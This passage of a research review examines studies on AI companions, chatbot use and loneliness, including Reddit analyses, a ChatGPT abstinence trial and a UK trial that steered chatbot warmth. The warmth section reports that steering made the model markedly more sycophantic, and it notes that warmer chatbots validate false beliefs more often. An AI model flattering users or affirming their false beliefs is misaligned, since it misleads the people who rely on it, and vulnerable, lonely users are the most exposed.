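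Another problem is that 63% of the original participants did not return. Most people from the first survey had left Prolific, the recruitment website, so the researchers couldn't contact them. Those who came back had lower well-being at the start and used chatbots less intensively. The researchers used the first survey to estimate how likely each person was to return and adjusted the results accordingly, but this can't fully correct for things they didn't measure. If people who made new friends during the year lost interest in both Character.AI and online surveys, the study would have missed many of those who did best.

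The same group tested displacement more directly in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), the trial in which ChatGPT users stopped using it for two weeks.

### Could companions widen social inequality?

If companions help people who already have friends and harm those who don't, they could widen the gap between the two groups even if the average effect is close to zero. Zhang Qiyang, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan, researchers in Singapore, make this argument in a September 2026 paper in *Nature Human Behaviour*, according to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026). They expect people with strong social ties to use companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation. They think isolated people are more likely to use them as a substitute and may gradually lose social skills through lack of practice.

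The paper proposes a framework for interpreting existing studies and reports no new trial. The studies SmarterArticles cites in support include a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues of 1,006 students who used Replika. Loneliness was reported by 90% of the students, which is consistent with lonely people being drawn to companions, but 3% of the students also said, unprompted, that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. Lonely users can evidently benefit from a companion, at least by their own account.

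SmarterArticles also cites the first Character.AI study, which supports only part of the argument. People with fewer close ties were somewhat more likely to seek companionship from chatbots. But the study did not find that companionship use was linked to a significantly larger drop in well-being for them than for people with many ties. It can't rule out a moderate difference, because so few people gave companionship as their main reason for using the chatbots.

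Inequality could still grow if companions did equal harm to everyone who used them for company, because isolated people use them for company more often. Based on the study's figures, this effect would probably be very small. People with one standard deviation fewer close ties were three percentage points more likely to choose companionship. Even if companionship use caused the whole 0.48-point difference in well-being, this extra use would lower their average by only about 0.014 points (0.03 times 0.48). The existing gap in well-being associated with having fewer close ties was around 35 times as large.

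Other research is divided. In Hu's survey of Chinese students, feeling supported by a chatbot predicted less loneliness mainly among those who already had plenty of human support, as the Singapore researchers would expect. But in Lu and Guo's trial, severely lonely students benefited from using Replika under a detailed plan. Perhaps isolated people can benefit from a companion with guidance but do worse without it. Nobody has tested this by giving the same companion, with and without such a plan, to both isolated and well-connected people.

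In 1998, Robert Kraut, a researcher on both Character.AI studies, and his colleagues reported that new internet users had become slightly lonelier and more depressed. According to SmarterArticles, these effects had largely faded when the team returned to the same households. But in a second, larger sample, internet use predicted better outcomes for people with plenty of social support and worse outcomes for people with little. The team called this "rich get richer", and the Singapore researchers use the same phrase. Early internet users were often talking to other people, so isolated users had a chance of making friends online that someone who talks only to a Character.AI persona doesn't have.

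## What companion users write and say about starting, keeping and losing a companion

The Character.AI surveys covered only what the researchers thought to ask about. Many companion users also write about their chatbots unprompted, often on Reddit, a website with separate forums for different topics. Old posts stay available, so researchers can compare what people wrote before and after they started using a companion.

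### Reddit posts before and after

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, searched the largest Replika forum for posts from January 2023 to February 2025 and found 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep". They then collected everything each person had posted anywhere on Reddit in the year before and the year after they first appeared on a Replika forum.

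People's language might have changed over those two years anyway, so the researchers compared these users with similar people who had not written about a companion. The three comparison groups were people who posted on forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, people who posted about the voice assistants Alexa and Google Assistant, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI.

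To match the groups, the researchers used people's earlier posts to estimate how likely each person was to appear on a Replika forum. This propensity score reflected how often people posted, which words they used, and how often they sounded lonely, depressed or suicidal. The researchers then compared Replika users only with people with similar scores, which left 1,984 Replika users and between 5,657 and 6,770 people in each comparison group.

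Computer programs trained on forums such as r/lonely and r/SuicideWatch classified each post by whether it sounded lonely, depressed or suicidal. The table shows how the share of such posts changed between the two years, apparently as a percentage of the earlier share.

| Language | Replika | ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini | Voice assistants | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | +3% | −43% | −47% | −30% |
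| Suicidal | +12% | −19% | −10% | −17% |
| Depressed | +8% | +3% | +18% | −4% |

According to the paper, Replika users' language became 63% to 106% lonelier than that of the comparison groups, and 28% to 52% more suicidal. The loneliness gap is large mainly because lonely posts became much rarer in the comparison groups, while they barely became more common among Replika users. Suicidal language did become more common among Replika users.

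The differences are also small in absolute terms. When Yuan and colleagues compared the before-and-after changes directly, Replika users had about 4 to 6 more lonely posts per thousand, 6 to 14 more suicidal posts and 13 to 18 more depressed posts than the other groups' trends would predict.

The researchers interpret two changes more favorably, as possible signs that people were working through difficult emotions. One was more expression of grief. However, the before-and-after comparison showed no significant increase relative to people who didn't post about AI. The grief scores are also based on how pleasant and how intense grief-related words are, so a higher score may not mean more grief.

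The other was a greater focus on other people. Words in this category became 10% to 13% more common among Replika users than in the comparison groups. Such categories usually consist of pronouns, and a word count doesn't show whether "she" refers to a person or a Replika. In one of the paper's example posts, "she" is a companion called Angel.

### Why a lonely post is not a diagnosis

The programs detect wording that is common on forums for lonely or suicidal people. They may well count somebody who writes "I was suicidal until I found my Replika" as suicidal, although the post describes a recovery. This matters because a person's second year starts when they first appear on a Replika forum, so it can include posts about why they wanted a companion, while the first year has no posts from those forums.

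The programs were right about 90% of the time in tests, but they can still be wrong about most of the posts they flag if posts about loneliness are rare. Suppose 20 posts in 1,000 are about loneliness. A program that is right 90% of the time about both kinds of post will correctly flag 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag 98 of the other 980. Such mistakes would cancel out in a comparison if they were equally common in both years, but they may become more common when someone starts writing about relationships instead of football.

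Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their matching can't account for events, such as a break-up, that people didn't mention on Reddit. They also warn that people who post about their companions are probably more involved with them than most users. Someone who tried Replika for a week and got bored would have little reason to join a forum about it.

### Eighteen interviews

The same team interviewed 18 American adults, recruited mainly from companion groups on Reddit and Facebook. Most had used more than one companion app. Many had started out of curiosity, because friends used one, or because they were lonely. One man whose girlfriend had died chose a celebrity persona on Character.AI as his new girlfriend because she had the same positive outlook.

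Users valued being able to talk at any hour without being judged. One woman said that companions "make you feel like at least someone values [you]". Others used them to practice for conversations with people. A man whose chats with a friend kept fizzling out picked the fictional character most like her and tried out what he wanted to say, which helped him organize his thoughts. The supplement hypothesis predicts this kind of use.

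Other accounts better fit the idea that chatbots displace human relationships. A young man said his family and friends complained that he spent too much time with chatbots. A woman aged between 18 and 24 no longer saw the need for friends and said, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." She had tried to put people first but kept ending up alone in bed, chatting with Replika.

The same woman also credited Replika with teaching her to think before making decisions, and complained that some of its replies sounded robotic. Accounts like hers make it hard to sort users into those a companion helps and those it harms. She could honestly have answered yes to a survey question about whether Replika had been good for her, even though she had largely given up on making friends.

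Yuan and colleagues describe these relationships as moving from experimentation to deeper involvement and then to a strong bond, with the risk of withdrawal greatest at the end. They adapted these stages from a 1978 model of human relationships. But they interviewed each person only once, so the order of the stages depends on people's memories and the researchers' interpretation. Eighteen interviews also can't show how many users reach the last stage.

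### Types of user

Sahandi and Banks (2026), in *Self-Expansion Through AI*, reanalyzed a survey of 467 adults in the US and UK who used AI socially. Three quarters of them named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT as their companion. Respondents had answered questions about how useful the AI was, how enriching the conversations felt, how in tune with it they felt, whether it could have feelings, and how far it had become part of who they were. The researchers used a statistical method called latent profile analysis to look for groups of people with similar patterns of answers.

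It produced five groups. Scores in the table run from 1 to 7, and "connection" means how much talking to the AI made people feel close to others and cared for.

| Group | Share of users | AI can feel | Connection | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-bonded | 6.5% | 3.9 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| Intimate-casual | 35.9% | 3.4 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Neutral-utilitarian | 22.2% | 3.4 | 4.3 | 3.9 |
| Disengaged-utilitarian | 27.2% | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
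| Objectified-utilitarian | 8.3% | 1.1 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

Even the people who felt closest to their AI were, on average, unsure whether it could feel anything. They also gave it the highest ratings for usefulness, so people seem to treat it as both a tool and a friend. This may help explain why so much companionship takes place on ChatGPT, where someone can get help with a spreadsheet and then talk about their day.

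Differences between the groups accounted for 34% of the variation in connection but only 4% of the variation in loneliness. Sahandi and Banks conclude that AI can meet an immediate need for closeness without resolving a wider lack of human company. They may be right, but part of the large difference in connection is to be expected, because people who feel in tune with an AI will tend to say that talking to it makes them feel connected.

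The users closest to their AI were the least lonely, which seems to contradict the Character.AI finding that people who used chatbots for companionship had lower well-being. But the closest group had only about 30 people, and they were significantly less lonely than just two of the other four groups. Their closeness to the AI may also not be why they were less lonely, since people with plenty of friends may find it easier to get close to anyone, including a chatbot.

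### Friends, partners, coaches and signs of addiction

In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify companions by role. The model extracted 8,207 exchanges between a person and a companion from 248,830 posts on seven Reddit forums, then assigned the companion in each exchange one role. Friend was the most common (36%), followed by romantic partner (31%) and coach (13%). Therapist accounted for 5%.

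The model also checked for six signs from a standard description of behavioral addiction, including using the chatbot to change one's mood, letting it dominate one's thoughts, feeling anxious without it, and neglecting other parts of life. Changing one's mood was the most common sign overall, and appeared in 38% of exchanges with chatbots acting as romantic partners. Soulmates and romantic partners were the roles most likely to dominate people's thoughts and behavior (32% and 29%), but disruption to work, relationships or personal goals was more common with coaches (25%), guardians (19%) and friends (17%).

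Surprisingly, disruption to people's lives was found more often when the companion acted as a coach than as a lover. This may simply be because people write more about work and personal goals when a companion is coaching them, which gives the model more chances to detect a problem. The percentages also refer only to exchanges that people chose to describe, so they don't show that a quarter of those who use a chatbot as a coach suffer disruption.

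The signs can be very mild. In one of the paper's examples, a user sends an AI boyfriend a photo of a burrito, then blushes and can't concentrate at work. The model counted this as two signs of addiction, but most people would call it a crush. It also found more than 10,000 harms in the 8,207 exchanges, including this user's distraction at work. Agarwal and colleagues stress that they did not diagnose anyone. Their results suggest that complaints vary by role, but they are poor evidence of how many users are addicted.

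### When a company changes or withdraws a companion

In February 2023, under pressure from regulators, Replika removed erotic role-play without warning. Users could still talk to their companions, but some felt their companions were no longer the same. De Freitas and colleagues found that users mourned the change and that their mental health suffered, according to *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). When another app, Soulmate, later shut down, most of the 58 users in a study by Jaime Banks experienced it as a serious loss. They often described it as a death, and many tried to recreate their companion elsewhere.

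The Replika episode may also have affected the Reddit results. If someone first joined a Replika forum in February 2023 to mourn the change, Yuan and colleagues could have counted them as a new companion user. Their distress would then have looked like an effect of having a companion rather than of losing part of one.

Do and colleagues listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company changed, restricted or withdrew a companion. In 11 of these, users lost a character, a model or the whole service. Other changes included limits on messages, stricter filters and new models that altered how characters behaved.

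The researchers studied the 19 events that had a clear date and a busy enough forum. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it, and labelled them with much the same programs as the earlier study. They then used a statistical model to predict, from the 90 days before each event, what people would have written without the change. The model also used posts from forums about films, mental health and Alexa, in case an outside event had upset people on all the forums.

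After a typical event, the odds that a post sounded anxious rose by about 10%, and the odds that it sounded stressed by about 6%. The odds of suicidal language rose by 11.5%, but the margin of error runs from a 1% fall to a 25% rise. If 20 posts in 1,000 had sounded suicidal before, an increase of 11.5% would bring that to about 22. There was no clear average increase in lonely or depressed language.

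The reaction was stronger when users lost something that sustained the relationship, such as a particular model or the ability to have romantic conversations. These losses raised the odds of suicidal language by 46% and of lonely language by 35%, compared with milder changes. Lonely language also increased more when the company offered no practical help, such as a way to save old conversations. All these figures are very uncertain because they come from only 19 events. The 46%, for example, could be anything from 10% to 91%.

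Much of the reaction seems to have been brief. The extra lonely language after changes without practical help declined by nearly 4% a day, a rate at which it would disappear in under two weeks. The researchers followed forums rather than individuals, so the decline doesn't show that everyone recovered. The most upset users may have stopped posting.

The researchers also selected most events partly because users had complained. An event with no record of complaints qualified only if people had lost access completely. The results are therefore weak evidence about the many updates that nobody minded. Part of the increase could also come from a change in who was posting, since someone who hasn't visited a forum for months may return when their companion disappears.

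These reactions are good evidence that some users were attached to their companions. They also fit the definition of emotional dependence, which includes distress at losing access. But they don't show that using the companion had harmed anyone. A widow may be miserable for weeks when her choir closes, and a gambler may be just as miserable when the casino closes. Distress shows how much people wanted what they lost, but we need other evidence to know whether it was good for them.

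Trials can provide some of that evidence. A UK trial randomly assigned people to different chatbots and then measured their distress at separation. Comparing Replika's users with the ChatGPT users who stopped for two weeks is less direct, because only the ChatGPT users had agreed to stop.

People who become attached to a companion risk losing it, even if using it does them no harm, and measures to protect users can make that loss more likely. Half of the 30 changes were made for safety or regulatory reasons, including Character.AI's decision in late 2025 to bar under-18s from open-ended chat, which followed the suicide of a 14-year-old user and legal pressure on the company. A ban like that may protect teenagers who would otherwise have become attached, but those who are already attached lose open-ended chat with their companions.

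## A trial in which ChatGPT users stopped for two weeks

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Dora Zhao and colleagues paid ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for two weeks. The participants who stopped became slightly less lonely than a comparison group and saw more people in person, but most of them had used AI for work and errands rather than company.

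### Taking a chatbot away

Most earlier trials gave a chatbot to people who hadn't asked for one, and the researchers often decided how long they should use it each day. These trials show what happens when someone starts using a chatbot. In *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, Zhao told Dolan (2026) that her team wanted to study sustained use instead. A woman who has asked ChatGPT for advice every day for two years may have got out of the habit of asking her sister. Three weeks with a new chatbot would probably not reproduce that change, but taking ChatGPT away might partly reverse it.

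This design also includes a group that doesn't use a chatbot, which the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. The design will become more useful as people who have never used AI become harder to find.

But the effects of stopping can differ from the effects of starting. If the sisters have drifted apart, two weeks may be too short for them to become close again, and the trial would understate how much ChatGPT had displaced. It could also overstate this if the woman rings her sister constantly in the first fortnight and then learns to manage alone.

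Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to go without AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded many of those most dependent on it.

### Who stopped, and how the researchers checked

The trial ran from May to July 2026. The team screened 7,900 American ChatGPT users on Prolific and enrolled 625 who had used ChatGPT at least 15 minutes a day for a month or more. They randomly assigned each person to give up AI assistants for 14 days or for one day.

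| | Two-week break | One-day break |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 306 | 319 |
| Bonus for abstaining | $80 | $5.71 |
| Answered the survey at the end of the two weeks | 263 (86%) | 237 (74%) |
| Of these, kept to their break | 214 (81%) | 217 (92%) |

A browser extension blocked 36 AI services in Chrome. It also checked the list of recent conversations in each person's ChatGPT account, which includes chats from phones and other devices. For other assistants on a phone, such as Gemini, the team had to rely on participants to report their use.

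The comparison group took a one-day break so that everyone would be in a study about giving up AI. This makes the trial's purpose harder to guess and should keep dropout rates similar in the two groups.

A quarter of the comparison group had left by the end, compared with 14% of those on the long break, perhaps because people on the long break had $80 at stake. If the people who left the comparison group mostly had busy social lives, those who remained would be lonelier, and the long break would look more effective than it was. It would look less effective than it was if mostly lonely people left. The researchers adjusted for dropout as far as their data allowed.

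### Less loneliness and more company

People on the two-week break reported a fall in loneliness that was 0.10 standard deviations larger than the comparison group's (β = −0.10, p = 0.03). If the break had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up about 3 times in 100. These figures imply a margin of error from roughly −0.19 to −0.01, so the true effect could be twice as large or close to zero.

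If the standard deviation were 10 points on the 20-item UCLA scale, the effect would be one point, which is how much a person's score falls if they change one answer from "sometimes" to "rarely".

Two weeks after people were free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations (β = −0.16, p = 0.02), or 1.6 points on the same assumption. The margin of error runs from about −0.30 to −0.02, so there is little reason to think the effect had grown. Among the 172 people on the long break who shared their usage records, ChatGPT use was lower afterwards than before, so they may have stayed less lonely because they were still partly abstaining, not because the break itself had a lasting effect.

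During the two weeks, people on the long break also reported meeting more people in person and spending more time socialising than the comparison group. The groups did not differ significantly in mood, general well-being or time spent working. At the follow-up, people who had taken the long break felt more competent and more in control of their choices than the comparison group, although they had not at the end of the break. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these effects take time to develop. But the trial measured many outcomes, so one or two late differences could also be due to chance.

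Loneliness fell further among people who had used ChatGPT for longer. This would make sense if users gradually get into the habit of asking a chatbot instead of other people. But early adopters may differ from others in ways unrelated to ChatGPT.

### Asking people instead of ChatGPT

About 85% of participants used AI mainly for productivity, and only 3.2% of their past chats concerned relationships or personal reflection, so few of them can have lost a confidant when they stopped. Zhao and colleagues think AI had replaced some of their conversations with people even though they used it for practical help rather than companionship. For example, someone who gets a curry recipe from ChatGPT doesn't ring her mother for it, and so misses whatever else they would have talked about.

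The idea comes partly from participants' written answers. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have used AI. Others felt less distracted or more present in conversations. But about 42% of the answers described little or no change in social interaction, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows*. Only 7.7% explicitly mentioned turning to people instead of AI.

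That 7.7% is too few to account for the whole average drop of 0.10 standard deviations. Each of them would have to have become about 1.3 standard deviations less lonely, which is implausible after two weeks of asking for recipes. Either many more people did the same without mentioning it, or something else also made people less lonely.

An exploratory mediation analysis suggested that socialising more and being more satisfied with one's social life may explain part of the drop in loneliness. But people who felt less lonely for some other reason may have socialised more as a result.

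Other researchers, using different methods, have also found signs of displacement through practical help, which strengthens the case for it. In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked 248 knowledge workers to imagine doing tasks with or without AI, and then to rate how likely they were to ask a particular colleague for help. Imagining that they had used AI lowered the average rating by 0.24 points on a five-point scale.

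The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points. It was small and not significant for looking up information, which some participants said they wouldn't bother a colleague with anyway. One participant said they would still value a colleague's help but would "need it less". People were more willing to ask for help if the colleague could see their work with the AI in a shared workspace, partly because they wouldn't have to explain everything from scratch. Participants reported what they would do in imagined situations, and they may behave differently under a real deadline.

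Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, had ten frequent users in South Korea give up chatbots for four working days and keep a diary. Participants had come to see asking people for help as burdening them. One avoided it for fear of seeming to ask questions they could easily have searched for. Without a chatbot, participants asked people anyway, and two found people more helpful than the chatbot.

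The diaries also record drawbacks of abstaining. Some participants put tasks off until they could use a chatbot again, and one had to reschedule work or stay late. Zhao and colleagues favor assistants that encourage people to work together, and don't recommend giving up AI altogether.

One person's use of AI can also deprive someone else of a conversation. *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025) draws on interviews with 17 computing students in North America. Students who asked classmates for help sometimes received a chatbot's answer or a suggestion to ask the chatbot. Students reported feeling isolated and missed solving problems with friends. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, participants stopped using ChatGPT individually, while most of their friends and coworkers presumably kept using it. The effect might be larger if a whole office stopped together.

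### Could the break itself have made people sociable?

Participants knew how long they had to abstain. Those locked out of ChatGPT for two weeks, who had to report on most days how many people they had seen, may well have guessed what the researchers expected. The comparison group's one-day break reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. It is somewhat reassuring that mood didn't clearly change, because participants who wanted to please the researchers would probably have said they felt happier too.

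Giving up almost any habit might also prompt people to socialise. A person may treat two weeks without AI as a fresh start and decide to call old friends and go to the gym. To test whether giving up AI in particular has this effect, researchers could pay another group the same amount to give up something else that people do alone on a screen, such as word games.

The statistical evidence for less loneliness is also fairly weak. The researchers chose the sample size to detect a difference of 0.30 standard deviations, three times the 0.10 they found. Judging by the p-value, an estimate had to reach about 0.09 to be statistically significant. If the true effect were 0.05, the researchers would usually have missed it, and would have found a significant drop only when chance made the effect look much bigger. The estimate of 0.10 may therefore be too high.

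Zhao and colleagues also departed from their preregistered analysis. They had planned to compare loneliness before and after the break, but their main results come from a mixed model that uses all the surveys. The planned comparison, adjusted for dropout, gave estimates of similar size and in the same direction, so the change of method is unlikely to have created the effect. But with a p-value of 0.03, a slightly smaller estimate could have not been statistically significant.

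A research grant from OpenAI helped pay the participants. The researchers had decided to study ChatGPT before they received the money, and OpenAI had no role in the design or analysis. The result was also probably not what OpenAI wanted.

*The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) offers the closest comparison. It reports trials of giving up social media that also gave the comparison group a short break. Among 19,857 Facebook users, those who stopped for six weeks before the 2020 US election scored 0.06 standard deviations better on a measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who stopped for one week. The ChatGPT trial was far too small to detect a change in mood of that size, so one may have occurred even though the trial didn't find it.

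### Companion apps

The trial can't show whether people who use Replika or Character.AI would be less lonely if they stopped, because its participants were ChatGPT users who mostly wanted practical help. Someone who stopped talking to a companion for two hours every night would have more time to fill than most participants did, and might spend some of it with friends. But that person may also have fewer friends to call, and may miss the companion badly, as many Replika and Soulmate users did.

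A similar trial with companion users would be worth running, though its results would be hard to generalise because the people willing to give up a companion for $40 a week would probably be those least attached to it. So far, the evidence that companions displace human contact comes mainly from correlations, such as those among Character.AI users, and from users' own accounts.

The result makes it more plausible that ChatGPT caused some of the drop in socialising among heavy users in the MIT and OpenAI trial. It also suggests that a chatbot can displace human contact without simulating empathy. If people lose touch partly because they no longer need each other's help, making ChatGPT colder would not solve the problem, because they could still ask it for things like recipes instead of asking each other.

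## A UK trial that varied how warm and personal the chatbot was

Kirk and colleagues, at the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, controlled chatbot warmth much more tightly than the study of a two-week break from ChatGPT or the MIT and OpenAI trial, neither of which was a good test of simulated affection. Over four weeks, people found warm chatbots more engaging than cold ones and were sadder when conversations ended, but warmth had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health.

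### Setting the dose of warmth

The researchers varied what they call relationship-seeking behavior, which includes showing personality, humor and emotion, claiming to have had personal experiences, gradually disclosing more about itself, and acting invested in the user. If someone mentions an argument with their boss, a relationship-seeking chatbot might say that it has had days like that too and wants to hear everything, while a relationship-avoiding one might list three ways to handle conflict at work.

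The simplest way to produce this difference is to give the model written instructions, as De Freitas and colleagues did with Jessie, but users can undo them. Kirk and colleagues told Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o to be warm, then had a simulated user ask for something more like a tool. Warmth dropped by about four points on a ten-point scale. In a trial that relied on instructions, people given a warm chatbot could therefore have made it cold.

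The team used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add to those numbers at one layer while the model is running:

steered activity = ordinary activity + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ (lambda) sets how much of the vector is added to the model's ordinary activity. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, the ordinary activity was (2, 5, 1) and the vector was (1, −2, 0). A λ of +0.5 would give (2.5, 4, 1), and a λ of −1 would give (1, 7, 1). The later layers use the altered numbers, which makes the whole reply warmer or colder.

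To find the vector, the team had language models write thousands of pairs of replies, with each pair containing a warm and a cold reply to the same message. A training program then adjusted the vector until adding it made the warm replies more likely and the cold ones less likely, and subtracting it did the reverse. The model's parameters stayed the same. This method requires access to a model's internal activity, so the researchers used Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta lets anyone download.

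The trial used five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, +0.5 and +1. At zero, the model behaved as Meta had trained it. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the chatbot became steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose, and that its replies stayed coherent. The steered model also kept its manner when asked to change it, but the team tested this at −1.5 and +1.5. People may have found the milder doses in the trial easier to override. The unsteered model was as easy to override as models given written instructions, so the main comparison is between the two warm doses and the two cold ones, excluding zero.

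Increasing the vector's dose made the model more sycophantic, or excessively agreeable, as well as warmer. Its score on a sycophancy test rose from 37% at a dose of −1.5 to 89% at +1.5. Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) also report that chatbots trained to sound warmer are more likely to validate false beliefs. Some of the effects of warmth in the trial may therefore come from the chatbot's sycophancy.

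### Twenty conversations or one

The main trial had 2,028 participants (2,026 in the first version of the paper), chosen to resemble the UK adult population. They chatted for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% finished, compared with under 40% of the people recruited for the MIT and OpenAI trial.

The researchers also randomly assigned half the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to discuss British political issues. Separately, they randomly gave half of all participants a chatbot with access to their earlier conversations. Combined with the five doses of warmth, this made 20 groups of about 100 people.

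Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered the final questionnaire a month later. They are the closest thing to a group without a chatbot, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to this study or the month-long one. Comparisons between the two are therefore less reliable than comparisons of warmth, topic or memory.

### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish between liking something (getting pleasure from it) and wanting it (feeling driven to have it again). The two usually go together, but smokers may crave cigarettes long after they stop enjoying them. Kirk and colleagues suspected that something similar, though milder, might happen with warm chatbots.

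The researchers measured liking by asking people after each conversation how engaging and likeable the chatbot was. They measured wanting mainly by asking once a week about separation distress, meaning how sad people felt when conversations ended. The table compares the warm and cold chatbots on scales from 0 to 100.

| Rating | Warm minus cold, averaged over the month | Change during the month |
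|---|---|---|
| Engaging | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| Likeable | +5.4 | Gap shrank |
| Helpful | +0.2 (not significant) | No clear change |
| Felt connected and understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warm chatbots |
| Sad when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warm chatbots |

The gap in engagement between the warm and cold chatbots narrowed over the month, but the warm ones were still ahead at the end. Ratings of the warm chatbots fell by 0.17 points per session, or about three points in total, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, or nearly four points. So people tired of warmth a little and came to appreciate a businesslike chatbot.

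Sadness when conversations ended rose by about 1.9 points a week on average. The paper's figures imply a rise of roughly 2.5 points a week at the warmest setting and 1.3 at the coldest, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.045). Most of the increase came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may reflect sadness that the trial was ending rather than a growing craving for the chatbot. Some may also have been sorry to lose the payments they received for taking part.

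Neither problem affects the average gap of six points between warm and cold chatbots, because both groups were equally close to the end and received the same pay. The gap is good evidence that warmth makes people more attached, but weaker evidence that it makes them emotionally dependent, because people can be sad that a conversation is over without needing another. A more direct test would be whether people with a warm chatbot came back more often when they could chat as much as they liked, but the trial fixed the number of sessions.

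The trial included one test of behavior. At the end of the month, participants learned that the servers would be shut down, and could either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. In the main trial, 44% said goodbye, compared with 28% of those who had chatted only once. People who said goodbye also reported more sadness than those who didn't (66 points compared with 36).

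People with warm chatbots were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than people with cold ones. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately warm chatbot, but they were also common with the coldest, perhaps because people were curious how such a formal machine would respond. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest chatbot, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions.

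Warmth had a clearer effect on whether people expected to seek AI companionship in future. Warm chatbots raised the stated likelihood by 5.8 points compared with cold ones, and discussing emotional topics rather than politics raised it by 7.4 points. The largest effect of warmth that Kirk and colleagues highlighted was on how people saw the chatbot, which moved 14.5 points from "tool" toward "friend", although the average participant still considered it more of a tool. People who had used a warm chatbot were also somewhat more inclined to believe that AI in general is conscious.

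### Why moderate warmth appealed most

The chatbot was most engaging at a dose of +0.5. Attachment and interest in future AI companionship also peaked there and were lower at +1. Kirk and colleagues compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people may feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to remember a childhood or is effusive with a stranger could well cause the same discomfort.

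The best level of warmth probably depends on the model and the user. Llama 3.1 70B came out in 2024 and is much smaller than the leading models. The preliminary study found that its warmest replies were coherent, but they might still have been clumsy. A model that writes better could perhaps show more affection before it became off-putting. The participants also hadn't asked for a companion. Someone who has chosen a romantic persona on Character.AI may want affection that someone chatting about housing policy would find absurd.

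### Who came to want it more while liking it less

Liking can fall and sadness can rise on average without both happening to the same people. The researchers therefore estimated a trend in liking and a trend in sadness for each participant, and sorted people by the direction of the two trends. These are the shares in the first version of the paper:

| | Sadness when conversations ended rose | Sadness when conversations ended fell |
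|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| Liking fell | 23.4% | 19.1% |

Kirk and colleagues treat the 23.4% (23.0% in the revised paper) whose liking fell while their sadness rose as showing signs of dependency. They sorted people without considering how large the changes were, so someone whose liking fell from 70 to 69 while their sadness rose from 20 to 22 would be in this group. The figure also includes people who had cold chatbots.

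The group is smaller than expected by chance. Sadness rose for 68.2% of participants, and liking fell for 42.5%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 29% of people would have shown both (0.682 × 0.425). So liking and wanting usually moved in the same direction, as they do with most things people enjoy.

Warmth made it more common for people to come to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The researchers express the increase as a "number needed to harm", a measure from medicine for how many people must be exposed to something for one extra person to be harmed. In the first version, judging by the odds ratio, about 21% of people with a cold chatbot and 26% of those with a warm one showed the pattern. The number needed to harm is 1 divided by this difference in risk, and 1 divided by 0.05 is 20. This means one extra person showed the pattern for every 20 who used a warm chatbot rather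 than a cold one.

The number was 12 for people who discussed emotional topics with a warm chatbot, compared with those who discussed politics with a cold one. This is an increase from about 18% to 26%. This comparison is the most like the difference between a companion and a search tool. In the revised paper, the two numbers are 23 and 11.

These numbers are imprecise. The p-value for warmth in the first version was 0.012 in a one-sided test, which considers only whether warmth makes the pattern more common. That implies a plausible range from about 10 people to well over 100. "Harm" is also a questionable word for a combination of two trends. The trial didn't show that people with this pattern were worse off, and warmth had no detectable effect on health.

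### Emotional and social health

The researchers measured social health and emotional health before and after the month. Social health was their combined score for loneliness and social contact, and emotional health covered depression, anxiety and general well-being.

In the first version, warm chatbots changed emotional health by −0.02 standard deviations compared with cold ones, with a margin of error from −0.10 to 0.06. For social health, the difference was 0.05, with a margin from −0.04 to 0.13. Both margins are narrow, so although warmth might have improved social health slightly, it is unlikely to have worsened it by 0.1 standard deviations, the amount by which the ChatGPT break reduced loneliness. People felt about three points better immediately after talking to a warm chatbot than after talking to a cold one, but this advantage also shrank over the month.

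Like the other trials with short daily sessions, however, this one would miss any harm that warmth does by making people stay longer.

The conversation topic made a small difference. In the first version, people who discussed emotional topics ended the month with emotional health 0.09 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics (margin of error 0.02 to 0.17 worse). The revised estimate is 0.06. If its margin of error is about as wide as before, the true difference could be zero.

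Kirk and colleagues read this less as harm from talking about feelings than as a missed chance to spend the time on something more beneficial. People who discussed politics for a month had better emotional health than people who had chatted only once (by 0.16 standard deviations in the first version and 0.09 in the revision), while those who discussed emotional topics for a month were about the same as the people who had chatted once.

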